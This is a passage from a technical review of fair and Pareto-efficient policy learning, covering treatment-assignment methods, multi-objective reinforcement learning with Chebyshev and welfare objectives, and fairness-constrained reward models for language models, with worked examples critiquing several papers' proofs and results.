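c₀√(v/n) + c₀√(log(2/γ)/n)

where v is the VC dimension of the policy class and c₀ is a constant. The bound holds when unfairness is the difference in treatment rates or in group welfares. It requires bounded outcomes, treatment probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1, and model errors that shrink at least as fast as n to the power −1/4.

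They also measure unfairness by envy, that is, whether members of one group would do better with the other group's characteristics and treatment. Estimating envy requires predicting outcomes for one group at characteristics typical of the other, so convergence can be slower than 1/√n.

When unfairness is the difference in treatment rates and the policy may not use group membership, no method can converge faster than 1/√n. The proof uses a treatment with no effect. Every policy is then efficient, so finding the least unfair one amounts to predicting people's group from their other characteristics, a classification problem with known limits. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from measuring unfairness, not from estimating the Pareto front.

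The slack λ/√n makes it likely that the estimated set contains the whole true front, but it also lets in policies that are not quite efficient. If a policy is within the slack for some weight, no other policy can raise both groups' welfare by more than the slack, apart from estimation error. But one group's avoidable loss can be as large as the slack divided by that group's weight. The smallest weight on the grid is also about 1/√n, so the possible loss stays near λ however many records there are.

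In the training programme without a capacity limit, a policy that admits all of group B's high scorers but only 15 of the 40 in group A has equal admission rates and average gains of 3.0 in each group, although P would give group A 8.0 without reducing group B's gain. With λ = 5 and 100 records, the smallest weight on group A is 1/11, so the weighted shortfall is 5/11 ≈ 0.45. This is below the slack of 0.5, so the policy counts as efficient. It still does with 10,000 records, when the shortfall is 0.0495 and the slack is 0.05. The proof requires an even larger λ, above the largest possible outcome, which is 10 here. Keeping the weights between, say, 0.05 and 0.95 would solve this, because a group's avoidable loss could then be at most 20 times the slack, which shrinks as the number of records grows.

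### The entrepreneurship programme

Viviano and Bradic's application uses entrepreneurship data that Lyons and Zhang collected in North America and that Bian and colleagues later used. The 335 students were all finalists for a place in the programme; about 26% are women and 53% took part. The outcome is whether a person worked in the start-up after the programme ended. Viviano and Bradic looked for linear cut-off rules that admit at most 150 people, using two sets of characteristics. Set 1 has years to graduation, entrepreneurial experience, region, major and school rank. Set 2 has the interviewers' score and school rank.

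They compared their method, under three measures of unfairness, with rules that maximise average welfare. One of those rules could use gender, another could not, and the last also had to benefit women at least as much as men. The welfare figures are estimated shares of each group working in the start-up:

| Rule | Women, set 1 | Men, set 1 | Weight on women, set 1 | Women, set 2 | Men, set 2 | Weight on women, set 2 |
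|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest by envy | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.384 | 0.372 | 0.195 | 0.487 |
| Fairest by signed admission gap | 0.432 | 0.224 | 0.847 | 0.374 | 0.180 | 0.924 |
| Fairest by absolute admission gap | 0.433 | 0.208 | 0.924 | 0.351 | 0.235 | 0.487 |
| Highest welfare | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.266 | 0.351 | 0.235 | 0.266 |
| Highest welfare, gender unused | 0.288 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.307 | 0.238 | 0.266 |
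| The same, women gain at least as much | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.266 | 0.307 | 0.238 | 0.266 |

With set 1, the rule with both fairness restrictions is worse than the unrestricted rule for women (0.331 against 0.376) and for men (0.265 against 0.272). This is the clearest example of their warning that fairness constraints can lead to dominated policies, though they don't always. Forbidding only the use of gender left women 8.8 percentage points worse off and men 1.3 points better off, and no other rule in the table dominates that one.

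"Do no harm" protects groups less than the name suggests, because the method does not limit how much one group may lose. With set 1, the fairest rule by absolute admission gap raises women's share by 5.7 points and lowers men's by 6.4, compared with the highest-welfare rule. The average falls by about 3 points because about three-quarters of applicants are men. The rule is still efficient because women gain while men lose. The weight on women rose from 0.266, their share of applicants, to 0.924 without anyone having to argue for that number. Viviano and Bradic count this as an advantage, because a weight fixed beforehand would be hard to justify to the public. A sceptic could answer that the method still uses a weight and only makes it harder to debate.

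One entry conflicts with the method's definition. With set 2, the fairest rule by envy has a weight of 0.487, at which its weighted welfare is 0.281, but the highest-welfare rule, from the same class, scores 0.291 at that weight. The difference is far larger than rounding error or the application's slack of about 10⁻⁶. The cause may be a misprint or the solver's time limit, which can stop it before it finds the optimum. The theorem that the estimated set contains the whole front also does not apply to these results, because it requires a slack of at least order 1/√335 ≈ 0.05.

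The same 335 records were used both to choose the rules and to estimate their welfare. Only about 89 of them belong to women, so a difference of 5.7 points is about five women. The table illustrates well how the method behaves, but it is weak evidence about which rule would work best for next year's applicants.

They also ran 500 simulations modelled on these data, with 400 applicants each, comparing their method with welfare maximisation under a cap on the admission gap. Their method gave women more welfare and men less, and it produced a smaller gap. The gap was men's admission rate minus women's, without the absolute value, so it keeps falling once women are more likely than men to be admitted. When the cap is already close to zero, much of the extra "fairness" probably comes from admitting women at a higher rate than men.

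### Where the lemma needs a convex class

A policy that maximises a weighted sum of the groups' welfare is efficient whatever the policy class, but the converse, that every efficient policy maximises such a sum, needs convexity. Viviano and Bradic's appendix uses the same separating-line proof as Kim and colleagues, and both infer convexity from the linearity of each group's welfare in the policy. That inference also requires the class to contain the averages of its policies, or others at least as good for both groups, and neither proof mentions this. Linear cut-off rules, the class in the entrepreneurship application, usually don't meet this condition.

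In a small example of what can go wrong, an agency is limited to treating people on one side of a single age cut-off. Treating the young adds 6 to the average welfare of group 1 and nothing to that of group 2. Treating the old adds 6 for group 2 and nothing for group 1. Treating the middle-aged takes 4 from each group.

| Whom the rule treats | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
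| Young | 6 | 0 |
| Young and middle-aged | 2 | −4 |
| Everyone | 2 | 2 |
| Middle-aged and old | −4 | 2 |
| Old | 0 | 6 |

"Everyone" is efficient because the only rules that give one group more than 2 leave the other with nothing. But no weighted sum selects it, because its weighted welfare is 2 for every α, while the better of "young" and "old" always scores at least 3.

Suppose half of group 1 is young and a quarter is old, while a quarter of group 2 is young and half is old. Treating everyone then leaves no gap in treatment rates, while treating only the young or only the old leaves a gap of 0.25. "Everyone" is the fairest efficient rule, but the estimator will discard it once the slack falls below 1. This also contradicts a corollary in the paper, which states that if maximising welfare under a fairness cap gives an efficient policy, the new method's policy is at least as fair. With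 a cap of zero and groups of equal size, capped maximisation gives "everyone", which is efficient and fairer than any policy the weighted-sum search can return.

The Chebyshev score does not have this problem. With a reference point of (7, 7) and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 5 for "everyone" and at least 7 for every other rule.

For cut-off rules, the method therefore still returns efficient policies, apart from slack and estimation error, but they may not be the fairest efficient ones. The regret bound is relative to the fairest maximiser of a weighted sum, which can be less fair than the fairest efficient policy. The table doesn't show how much this mattered for the 335 students.

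Randomisation helps only if the policy class is convex, meaning closed under averaging. Viviano and Bradic use convex classes in their capacity example and in their simulations, where treatment probabilities are linear in a person's characteristics. They also tried rules with one treatment probability on each side of a line, and found that these enlarged the set of efficient outcomes. But averaging two such rules with different lines can produce four probabilities, so this class isn't convex.

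Even for a convex class, the proof yields only nonnegative weights, not the strictly positive ones stated in the lemma. The ends of a curved front may need a weight of zero. Kim and colleagues allow zero weights in their version, which recovers the ends but also admits policies that are only weakly Pareto optimal.

### Scrubbers at 459 power plants

The largest application of the approach so far concerns scrubbers, devices that remove at least 90% of a coal plant's sulphur dioxide. Kim and colleagues linked 459 coal-fired plants to death rates in 35,036 US postal areas, computed from 2,213,471 Medicare records for 2005. They used an atmospheric model to estimate how strongly each plant was connected to each area. They then compared the quarter of areas with the highest share of Medicare enrollees who also qualified for Medicaid, a sign of poverty, with all the others. They measured unfairness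 as the difference between the two groups' average reductions in mortality.

A scrubber affects many areas at once, so no policy can treat the two groups separately. This makes conflicts between the groups harder to avoid than in the training programme, where each admission affects one person.

They estimated that about 99% of possible scrubbers would lower mortality, with smaller benefits for the high-poverty areas. Equipping every plant would cost about $48.8 billion. They then searched for policies at budgets from 10% to 100% of that sum:

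- **Starting from no scrubbers at all,** the program found no fair and efficient policy at 10% of the full cost. It found one from 12%, roughly what the scrubbers already installed in 2005 had cost.
- **Adding to the scrubbers of 2005,** it found nothing better at 10–20%, and the first fair addition came at 30%.
- **Guaranteeing the low-poverty areas** the benefit they would get from welfare maximisation at a 20% budget raised the cost to at least 30%. Matching the benefit at a 50% budget took at least 60%.

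At the same budget, policies that maximised total benefit saved more lives than the fair policy but left a larger disparity.

The missing policies at low budgets may result from the formulation. If "efficient" means that no other policy within the budget is better, then an efficient policy exists at any budget, and so does a fairest one among the efficient policies. As written, the program compares each policy with the best in the whole class and imposes the budget as a separate constraint, so a tight budget can rule out every policy that passes the efficiency test. Viviano and Bradic avoid this by including the capacity limit in the definition of the class.

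The authors also remark that achieving fairness means treating less. But if nearly every scrubber helps both groups, leaving out an affordable one harms both, and the efficiency requirement should prevent that.

One of the supporting theorems has its condition backwards. It states that the estimated set contains the true front with high probability if the slack constant λ is small enough, but a larger slack admits more policies and so can only make containment more likely. The mistake is in the use of Markov's inequality, where λ belongs in the denominator. The correct argument requires λ to be large enough, as in Viviano and Bradic's version.

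The lemma is safer to use for the plants than for the students, as long as only the budget restricts the plants' treatment probabilities. But a regulator eventually has to turn a probability of 0.4 into a scrubber or no scrubber, and the budget and fairness then hold only on average.

### The reverse order: value under a fairness constraint

Bearth and colleagues contrast their method with Viviano and Bradic's. They look for the fair policy with the highest value, because an agency may accept a loss for one group to achieve fairness. They also want to handle more than two groups, such as the four in their Swiss data.

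The two orders can lead to opposite choices. If admission rates must be equal and places are unlimited, the highest-value policy for the training programme is the lottery, worth 450. Putting efficiency first gives P, worth 550, with a gap of 0.5. With 40 places, equal rates give each group 20 places, for a value of 330, compared with 400 for the split of 25 and 15.

Viviano and Bradic allow for legal requirements, which they would build into the policy class before looking for the front. This works in the training programme, but if the requirement is equal admission rates, the admission gap can no longer serve as the fairness criterion. With equal rates and no limit on places, the efficient policies range from admitting 15 people per group, with average gains of 3.0 and 3.0, to admitting 40 per group, with gains of 8.0 and 1.0. All of them have an admission gap of zero, so the programme would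 need a second measure of unfairness to choose between them, such as the difference in gains, or a weight on each group after all.

Bearth and colleagues impose fairness by changing the data before the search. For each characteristic, they find a person's rank within their own group and replace the person's value with the value at the same rank in the whole population. For example, if a foreign woman's past earnings exceed those of 70% of foreign women, they replace her earnings in the data with the amount that exceeds the earnings of 70% of everyone. A decision tree that uses the adjusted values can no longer separate the groups by that characteristic alone. To keep the tree readable, they translate each cut-off back into the original units, separately for each group. Where many people share the same value, the translated rule splits them between the two branches at random.

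They tested this on 64,262 unemployed people, using separate parts of the sample to estimate programme effects, choose the trees and evaluate them. Each tree assigned people to programmes by age, past earnings and whether they had a degree. Value and disparity have the same scales as before:

| Tree | Months in work | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| May use gender and nationality | 17.909 | 0.459 |
| May not use them | 17.882 | 0.266 |
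| May not use them, adjusted outcome predictions | 17.880 | 0.248 |
| Adjusted characteristics, translated back | 17.884 | 0.087 |
| Both adjustments, translated back | 17.882 | 0.077 |

Deleting gender and nationality removed less than half of the disparity. Adjusting the characteristics removed about four-fifths and reduced work by 0.025 months per person, which is less than a day.

The adjustment only approximates the constraint because it treats each characteristic separately. Combinations of characteristics can still reveal the group, and a statistical test still rejects independence for both adjusted trees. Sending everyone on a computer course would satisfy the constraint exactly and lose only another 0.011 months compared with the tree that adjusts the characteristics alone. Because these differences are so small, we can't learn much from the data about the loss a strict constraint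 would cause elsewhere.

The average also doesn't show which groups lose. Moving from the unadjusted to the adjusted tree produced both gains and losses, mainly among people with a weak attachment to the labour market. A policy value averaged over all four groups would be the same whether gains offset the losses within each group or the losses fell mostly on one group, and only the second case would count as harm to a group in Viviano and Bradic's sense.

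## 2023–2026: sequential decisions, randomised policies and trainable Chebyshev objectives

An employment office usually makes several decisions about a person. It may offer a basic course, see how the person does, and then decide whether to offer an advanced one. Reinforcement learning trains policies for such sequences. At each step the policy observes a state, such as the person's record so far, and picks an action, which earns a reward and influences the next state. The policy's value is the expected sum of the rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With several objectives, each step earns one reward per objective, and the policy has one value per objective.

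In 2013 Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé first tried using the Chebyshev score in sequential decisions, applying it to the choice of action at each step. But the score depends on the largest of several sums, which cannot be split into separate calculations for each step. In an example adapted from *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026), an agent has already earned 10 of one reward and none of another, and can now earn either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With equal weights and the same reference value for both rewards, the best policy under the Chebyshev score is the one whose lower total is higher. An agent that looks only at the rewards still to come picks (5, 5) and ends with (15, 5), although (0, 10) would have given it (10, 10). A weighted sum avoids this problem because past rewards add the same amount to every option.

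### Why weighted sums suffice in principle

Weighted sums can select every Pareto-optimal policy if the attainable values form a convex set. For over a decade, researchers believed that this set is generally not convex in sequential problems. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that it is convex if the policy class contains every stationary randomised policy, meaning every rule that assigns fixed action probabilities to each state.

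The shortest proof uses state-action frequencies. Let x(s, a) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(state s and action a at step t)

1. Every value is linear in x, since Vᵢ is the sum of x(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ.
2. The frequencies of any policy are non-negative and satisfy, for every state s′,
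 Σₐ x(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a),
 where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. In words, the time spent in a state equals the time that flows into it. These equations are linear, so the average of two tables that satisfy them also satisfies them.
3. Any such table belongs to a stationary policy, the one that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/Σₐ x(s, a).

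Kallenberg proved in 1983 that the frequencies form a convex set. The values are linear in the frequencies, so they also form a convex set. For any two value vectors, some policy therefore attains their average.

The policy in step 3 usually differs from the average of the two original rules. Suppose that under one rule, 80% of applicants take the basic course and all of them go on to the advanced one, while under the other, 20% take the basic course and none go on. On average, 50% take the basic course and 40% the advanced one. To reproduce this, a single rule must admit 50% to the basic course and 80% of those to the advanced one. Averaging the rules' probabilities would admit only half of those on the basic course to the advanced one, so 25% of applicants would reach it.

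### What goes wrong in training

Lu and colleagues illustrate their theory with a problem that has two states and two actions. In state 1, action a earns (1, 5) and action b earns (5, 1). In state 2, a earns (10, 1) and b earns (5, 2). Whatever the action, each state is equally likely to come next, and γ is 0.5. Starting from state 1, the four rules without randomisation have these values:

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | First value | Second value |
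|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 4 | 8.5 |
| a | a | 6.5 | 8 |
| b | b | 10 | 2.5 |
| b | a | 12.5 | 2 |

None of the four deterministic rules dominates another, but no weighted sum selects the rule worth (10, 2.5). That rule is no longer Pareto-optimal once randomisation is allowed, because taking action a with probability 0.4 in state 1 and always in state 2 earns (10.1, 4.4), which is better on both objectives.

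Let w be the weight on the first reward and 1 − w the weight on the second. The best rule earns rewards of (4, 8.5) for w below 1/6, (6.5, 8) for w between 1/6 and 1/2, and (12.5, 2) for w above 1/2. Every randomised policy on the front ties with one of these corners at w = 1/6 or w = 1/2, as on the straight front of the training programme. Lu and colleagues add that most algorithms favour deterministic policies, because a problem with a single reward always has a deterministic optimum. Estimation errors also move the target from one corner to another, which makes training unstable.

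They fix this by adding α times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities to every reward. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. The front then has no flat stretches, so each weight has exactly one best value vector, which moves continuously with the weight. In the two-state problem with α = 0.5, the probability of action a in state 1 is 0.69 at w = 0.45, 0.50 at w = 0.5 and 0.31 at w = 0.55. Without the entropy bonus, it jumps from 1 to 0 at w = 0.5. At w = 0.5, the bonus lowers the sum of the two values from 14.5 to 14.46, because the policy takes the worse action in state 2 about 2% of the time.

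On four simulated walking and running robots, each with two to four rewards, their method outperformed earlier weighted-sum methods and varied less between training runs. It needed a different α for each robot, from 0.005 to 0.2. When they varied α on the one-legged robot, a value of 0.8 lowered its final performance.

### When one objective is a gap between groups

The convexity theorem covers objectives that add up over the steps and are therefore linear in the frequencies. A group's admission rate is linear if the policy can't change the size of the group, because the rate is then the frequency of admitting its members divided by a fixed number. The signed gap between two such groups' rates is linear too. The extended set is therefore convex, as it was for one-step lotteries, and weighted sums still suffice in principle.

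But V − mU is not a sum of rewards, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can't maximise it directly. It can maximise V with a fixed penalty for every admission from group A and a matching bonus for every admission from group B. Since mU is the largest value of σ times the signed gap for σ between −m and m, the programme can search over the penalty σ as well, choosing the policy to maximise V minus σ times the signed gap and σ to minimise it. Agarwal and colleagues used signed penalties in the same way for classifiers, and here too the solution is generally a mixture of policies.

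In a sequence, however, the policy controls the denominator of many natural rates. One example is the share of basic-course trainees who go on to the advanced course. Suppose one policy gives basic places to 80% of group A and 20% of group B and sends all of these trainees on, while another gives places to 20% of A and 80% of B and sends none on. Neither policy has a gap between the groups in this rate. When we average their frequencies, half of each group takes the basic course, but 80% of A's trainees and only 20% of B's go on, a gap of 0.6.

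This can make the Pareto front non-convex even when every randomised policy is available. Suppose members of group A lose 4 in the basic course and gain 10 in the advanced one, while members of group B gain 6 in the basic course and lose 10 in the advanced one. A policy's value is the sum of the two groups' average gains, and its gap is the difference between the groups in the share of trainees who go on to the advanced course. The gap counts as zero if one group has no trainees. The policy with the highest value gives A both courses and B only the basic one, for a value of 12 and a gap of 1. With no gap, the highest value is 6, reached by giving only B the basic course and nobody the advanced one. With a gap of 0.5, the highest value is 7, below the 9 on the straight line between those two policies. A weighted sum picks a gap of 1 if the weight on the gap is below 6 and no gap if it is above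 6. It never picks the policy with value 7, which the Chebyshev score can select.

Bian and colleagues' action-fairness measure compares admission probabilities among people with the same characteristics. It has a similar problem when decisions are made over several steps. Earlier decisions determine how many people with given characteristics reach a later stage, so the probabilities at that stage are also ratios of frequencies.

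### The Chebyshev score as a game

For objectives that are sums of rewards, Qiu and colleagues found that weighted sums and the Chebyshev score can both reach every Pareto-optimal policy in the randomised class, but that only the Chebyshev score can do so in the deterministic class. They prefer it in both cases because different weights reach different points of a flat front. To train with it, they rewrite the maximum:

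S(π) = max over w of Σᵢ wᵢ λᵢ (Vᵢ* + ι − Vᵢ(π))

The λᵢ are the user's preference weights, Vᵢ* is the highest attainable value of reward i, and ι is a small margin that puts the reference point beyond the ideal point. The wᵢ are non-negative and add up to one. A weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the largest number, so the maximum over w equals the Chebyshev score. For fixed w, finding the best policy is an ordinary problem with the single reward Σᵢ wᵢ λᵢ rᵢ(s, a), which does split step by step. Training becomes a game in which the policy is updated to lower the expression and w to raise it.

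Each round of their algorithm, TchRL, has four steps:

1. Multiply each wᵢ by a factor that grows with the estimated weighted shortfall on objective i, and rescale the results to add up to one.
2. For each objective, update a helper policy that pursues it alone, to estimate Vᵢ*.
3. Update the main policy to the best one for the combined reward.
4. Run all these policies and add the results to the data.

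The estimates include a bonus for actions the algorithm has rarely tried in a given state, so it explores them. The algorithm outputs an equal mixture of the main policies from all rounds.

Applying this game to the training programme with lotteries shows how it handles ties. The reference point is a loss of −20 and a gap of −0.1, and the preference weights are 1/160 and 1/0.6. Together, w and these weights set a penalty per unit of gap, in units of loss. If the penalty is above 200, the best reply is the lottery for 25 places. Its weighted shortfalls are 0.75 on the loss and 0.17 on the gap, so weight moves to the loss and the penalty falls. If the penalty is below 200, the best reply is P, with shortfalls of 0.13 and 1, so the penalty rises. The penalty stays near 200, and the replies settle at about 40% P and 60% lottery. This mixture has a gap of 0.2 and a value of 490, which is the Chebyshev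 solution for these weights.

Qiu and colleagues prove that with m objectives, S states, A actions and H steps per episode, reaching a score within ε of the minimum takes on the order of mH⁴S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many episodes. Because each new set of preference weights would require a new run, they also give a version that explores the environment once, using on the order of H⁶S²A/ε² episodes, and then computes a policy for any weights from the stored data. If the hidden constants are similar, with two objectives and ten steps this single exploration takes about as many episodes as 50 separate runs.

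These results assume a finite number of states and apply only to randomised policies, because the algorithm outputs a mixture. Qiu and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies as an open question. In theory, the Chebyshev score has its clearest advantage for deterministic policies, because weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal ones entirely.

### Replacing the maximum with a smooth function

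Xi Lin and colleagues proposed a smooth version of the score in 2024, and Qiu and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning. For objectives fᵢ to be minimised and a smoothing parameter μ > 0, it is

S_μ(π) = μ log Σᵢ exp(λᵢ (fᵢ(π) − zᵢ)/μ)

The exponential makes the largest term dominate the sum. With k objectives, S_μ is never below the plain score S and exceeds it by at most μ log k. In the game, smoothing adds μ times the entropy of w, which prevents all the weight from going to one objective. The algorithm then learns w faster, but exploration still determines the total number of episodes.

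With positive weights, the smooth score decreases whenever one objective improves and none worsens, so every minimiser is Pareto optimal. Minimising the plain score guarantees only weak Pareto optimality. Qiu and colleagues proved that, at any μ, every Pareto-optimal randomised policy minimises the smooth score for some positive weights. For deterministic policies, this holds only if μ is small enough.

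Among the sixteen rules, the size of μ can change which rule wins. With weights 1/160 and 1/0.3 and μ = 0.1, Q has a lower smooth score than R (1.07 against 1.25), as it does under the plain score. With μ = 1, R has the lower score (1.59 against 1.69). But a small μ can make ties hard to break. With weights 0.0001 and 10, R and "admit nobody" tie under the plain score. R's smooth score is lower by 0.01 at μ = 1 but by only 0.0000025 at μ = 0.1, which an approximate solver would miss.

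The guarantee for randomised policies also relies on the value vectors forming a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. If the programme squares the gap, the front curves, and the smooth score can't select the lottery with no gap, for the same reason that the augmented Chebyshev score can't.

### Smoothing that adapts during training

Neural network policies learn by gradient steps, but the gradient of a plain maximum comes entirely from the objective that is currently worst, so it jumps whenever a different objective becomes the worst. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) uses the smooth score and adjusts μ during training. The value of μ falls steadily from high to low, but rises again when more than 40% of objective pairs have gradients that point in opposing directions. The method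 also uses gradient projection, which removes from each objective's gradient the part that conflicts with another's.

They trained a ground robot in simulation to search for scattered objects, limit its exposure and explore the area. The table gives each method's hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that its results dominate, averaged over eight sets of preference weights with five training runs each.

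| Method | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.291 |
| Full method without the conflict signal | 0.295 |
| Full method with μ fixed at 5 | 0.290 |
| Full method without gradient projection | 0.187 |
| Smooth score alone, best of six fixed μ | 0.200 |
| Weighted sum | 0.199 |
| Plain Chebyshev score | 0.122 |

The full method clearly beat all the simpler ones, but adaptive smoothing explains little of the gain. Removing the conflict signal did not hurt performance, and a fixed μ of 5 did equally well on average, though it gave the worst result of all settings for some preferences. Without gradient projection, the method performed worse than the weighted sum. The formula for the policy update adds the objectives' projected gradients with equal weight, while the Chebyshev weights appear in the training of the network that predicts future rewards, so they may affect the policy only indirectly.

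Murillo-González and colleagues motivate the smooth score by pointing out that weighted sums can't reach the non-convex parts of the front. Lu and colleagues proved that the front has no such parts if every randomised policy is available. A neural network represents only some of these policies, so its front could still have them. In this experiment, though, the weighted sum did much better than the plain Chebyshev score, which suggests that unstable training was a bigger problem than non-convexity.

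### Fairness across objectives

Another approach builds fairness into the function that combines the values. Siddique and colleagues use the generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts the values from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. With weights 2 and 1, the values (3, 1) score 2 × 1 + 3 = 5 and (2, 3) score 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. Raising any value raises the score, so a maximiser is Pareto optimal. Moving reward from a better-off objective to a worse-off one also raises the score, as long as their order doesn't reverse.

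This function is the smallest of several weighted sums, and Siddique and colleagues prove that its maximiser is among the policies that weighted sums select. This holds only if tied policies count as selected. In the two-state problem of Lu and colleagues, the best corner, (6.5, 8), scores 21 on this function, while the randomised policy worth (7.25, 7.25) scores 21.75. A weighted sum with equal weights ties this randomised policy with (12.5, 2), which scores only 16.5 on the function.

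Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, point out the same problem for strictly concave welfare functions such as the sum of the logarithms of the values. Maximising these over state-action frequencies is a convex problem, and its solution implies a weight for each objective, much as in Negishi's proof. But maximising the weighted sum with those weights can still return a tied policy with much lower welfare. Their method learns from past records and penalises policies that differ from the recorded behaviour. The penalty makes the best policy unique, so maximising the welfare function and maximising the weighted sum give the same policy. In a small simulated building with three goals, maximising total reward favoured the nearest goal. Maximising the sum of logarithms spread the visits almost evenly and kept 95% of the total reward.

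Siddique and colleagues also argue that policies should remember the rewards earned so far, as in the example of the agent with (10, 0). However, they define welfare on expected totals, and for that purpose memory adds nothing to randomisation, because a stationary randomised policy can reproduce the state-action frequencies of any policy with memory. Memory matters if fairness has to hold in every episode. Suppose an agent arrives in a state with (10, 0) half the time and (0, 10) otherwise. With memory, it can earn whichever reward it lacks and finish with (10, 10) every time. If it chooses at random instead, its expected totals are the same, but it finishes with (20, 0) or (0, 20) half the time.

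They trained three algorithms, each using one network for any preference weights, on problems with two to seven objectives: protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat; gathering gold, gems and stones; and advertising seven products. The new methods had higher welfare scores than three existing ones on all three problems, as expected, since only the new methods were trained to maximise that score. Hypervolume is a more neutral test. The version with memory and randomisation reached 24.4 on the gathering problem, against 17.5 for the best competitor. On the other two problems, its lead was smaller than the variation between training runs.

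Fairness here means balance between objectives, such as the densities of two species. It becomes fairness between groups of people only if each objective is one group's reward. Even then, the Chebyshev function depends on the units and on each group's starting position, and it doesn't measure how often each group receives an action.

When participants are interchangeable, the trade-off can disappear. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) studies a platform that allocates work among participants such as taxi drivers. Its fairness measures are concave, do not depend on who receives which reward, and equal c when everyone earns c. If all participants start from the same situation and face the same rules, the platform can assign their roles at random. Everyone then has the same expected reward, the average, and concavity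 ensures that the fairness measure does not fall. Maximising fairness therefore reduces to maximising a weighted sum of the platform's reward and the participants' average reward. The argument doesn't apply to groups A and B in the training programme, because they have different shares of high scorers.

### Fair reward models for language models

Developers of language models often train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, then tune the language model to give answers with high predicted rewards. Biased comparisons can bias the reward model and, through it, the language model's answers. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) add fairness constraints when training the reward model. One version requires the average probability that the reward model assigns to the answer people preferred to be nearly equal across demographic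 groups.

The trade-off they analyse arises in the next stage, where the tuned policy maximises

expected reward − β × D(π, π_ref)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model π has moved from the original model π_ref. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original, which preserves both its abilities and its biases. A smaller β lets the fair reward change the model more. Choi and colleagues prove that the tuned model's unfairness is at most the original's plus √(2D). With D = 0.02, it can rise by at most 0.2. With D = 0.5 the limit is 1, which is no constraint on a gap between two rates because that gap can never exceed 1. If D is an average over all prompts, the bound can also fail for small groups. Suppose a group accounts for a tenth of the prompts, and tuning changes only how often the model gives that group a certain answer, from 50% to 60%. Then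 D is about 0.002 and the bound on the change is about 0.063, but the gap has changed by 0.1.

They also state that a fair reward model leads to a policy at least as fair as an ordinary one would, apart from a small error. The proof sketch assumes that reducing unfairness in the reward model can't increase it in the policy. But a reward model can agree with raters in two groups equally often and still lead to different answers for each group. If 90% of raters in one group prefer answer 1 and 90% in the other prefer answer 2, an accurate reward model agrees with both groups equally often. With β = 1 and an original model that gave both answers equally often, the tuned model would give answer 1 to 90% of one group and 10% of the other. Separately, the fairness certificate for the reward model applies to the average of the network's parameters over the training rounds. Averaging a neural network's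 parameters does not average its predictions, so a guarantee that holds for convex problems may not hold for the network.

The experiments used three small language models and a benchmark of questions that tempt a model to answer by stereotype. On questions whose context doesn't settle the answer, the bias score of one model, Gemma-2-2b, fell from 14.7 to 6.8 under the constraint on average probabilities, while its accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. Bias on these questions fell for all three models under each of three fairness constraints. However, the experiments compared these results only with the original models, not with the same models using an ordinary reward model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the fairness constraints.

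## 2026: action fairness, outcome fairness and value together

Most of the methods so far use one measure of unfairness at a time, although equal treatment and equal results can conflict. In January 2026 Bian and colleagues proposed double fairness learning (DFL), which handles action fairness, outcome fairness and value together. In *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Zhou had earlier studied decision-makers who can recommend a treatment but not impose it, and who want equity in both access to a service and its average results.

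### Two measures of unfairness

Let π(s, x) be the probability that the policy takes action 1 for a person in group s (0 or 1) with characteristics x. Let f(s, x, a) be that person's expected outcome after action a, and f_π(s, x) the average of this outcome over the policy's action probabilities. The two measures are

Δ₁(π) = E[(π(1, X) − π(0, X))²]

Δ₂(π) = E[(f_π(1, X) − f_π(0, X))²]

Δ₁ is the action measure introduced earlier, and Δ₂ makes the same comparison for outcomes. Under an all-or-nothing rule, each squared difference in Δ₁ is 0 or 1, so Δ₁ is the share of people whose decision depends on their group. Δ₂ is in squared units of the outcome. Bian and colleagues illustrate the difference with motor insurance. Two similar customers from different groups may get the same risk label and pay the same premium, but if the insurer pays one group's claims late or less often, Δ₂ is positive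 even though Δ₁ is zero.

The paper calls a policy with Δ₁ = 0 or Δ₂ = 0 "equal opportunity" fair. The name is confusing because, in classification, equal opportunity concerns only people whose true label is "yes".

### The counterfactual versions

Any policy that ignores the group has Δ₁ = 0, so this measure can be too lenient. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) describe an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. Pricing by colour overcharges them, even though the insurer does not use race.

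A decision is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same decision in the other group, after changing everything that group membership influences. Pricing by colour fails this test because some drivers would have had a car of a different colour. Kusner and colleagues prove that a rule passes if it uses only characteristics that group membership doesn't influence.

In an example from Bian and colleagues, Nancy scores 59 on an admissions test but would have scored 50 had she been male. A counterfactually fair policy gives a woman with 59 and a man with 50 the same chance. The measures then compare each person with their own counterfactual version, in group S′ with characteristics X′:

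Δ₁(π) = E[(π(S, X) − π(S′, X′))²]

and Δ₂ does the same with f_π.

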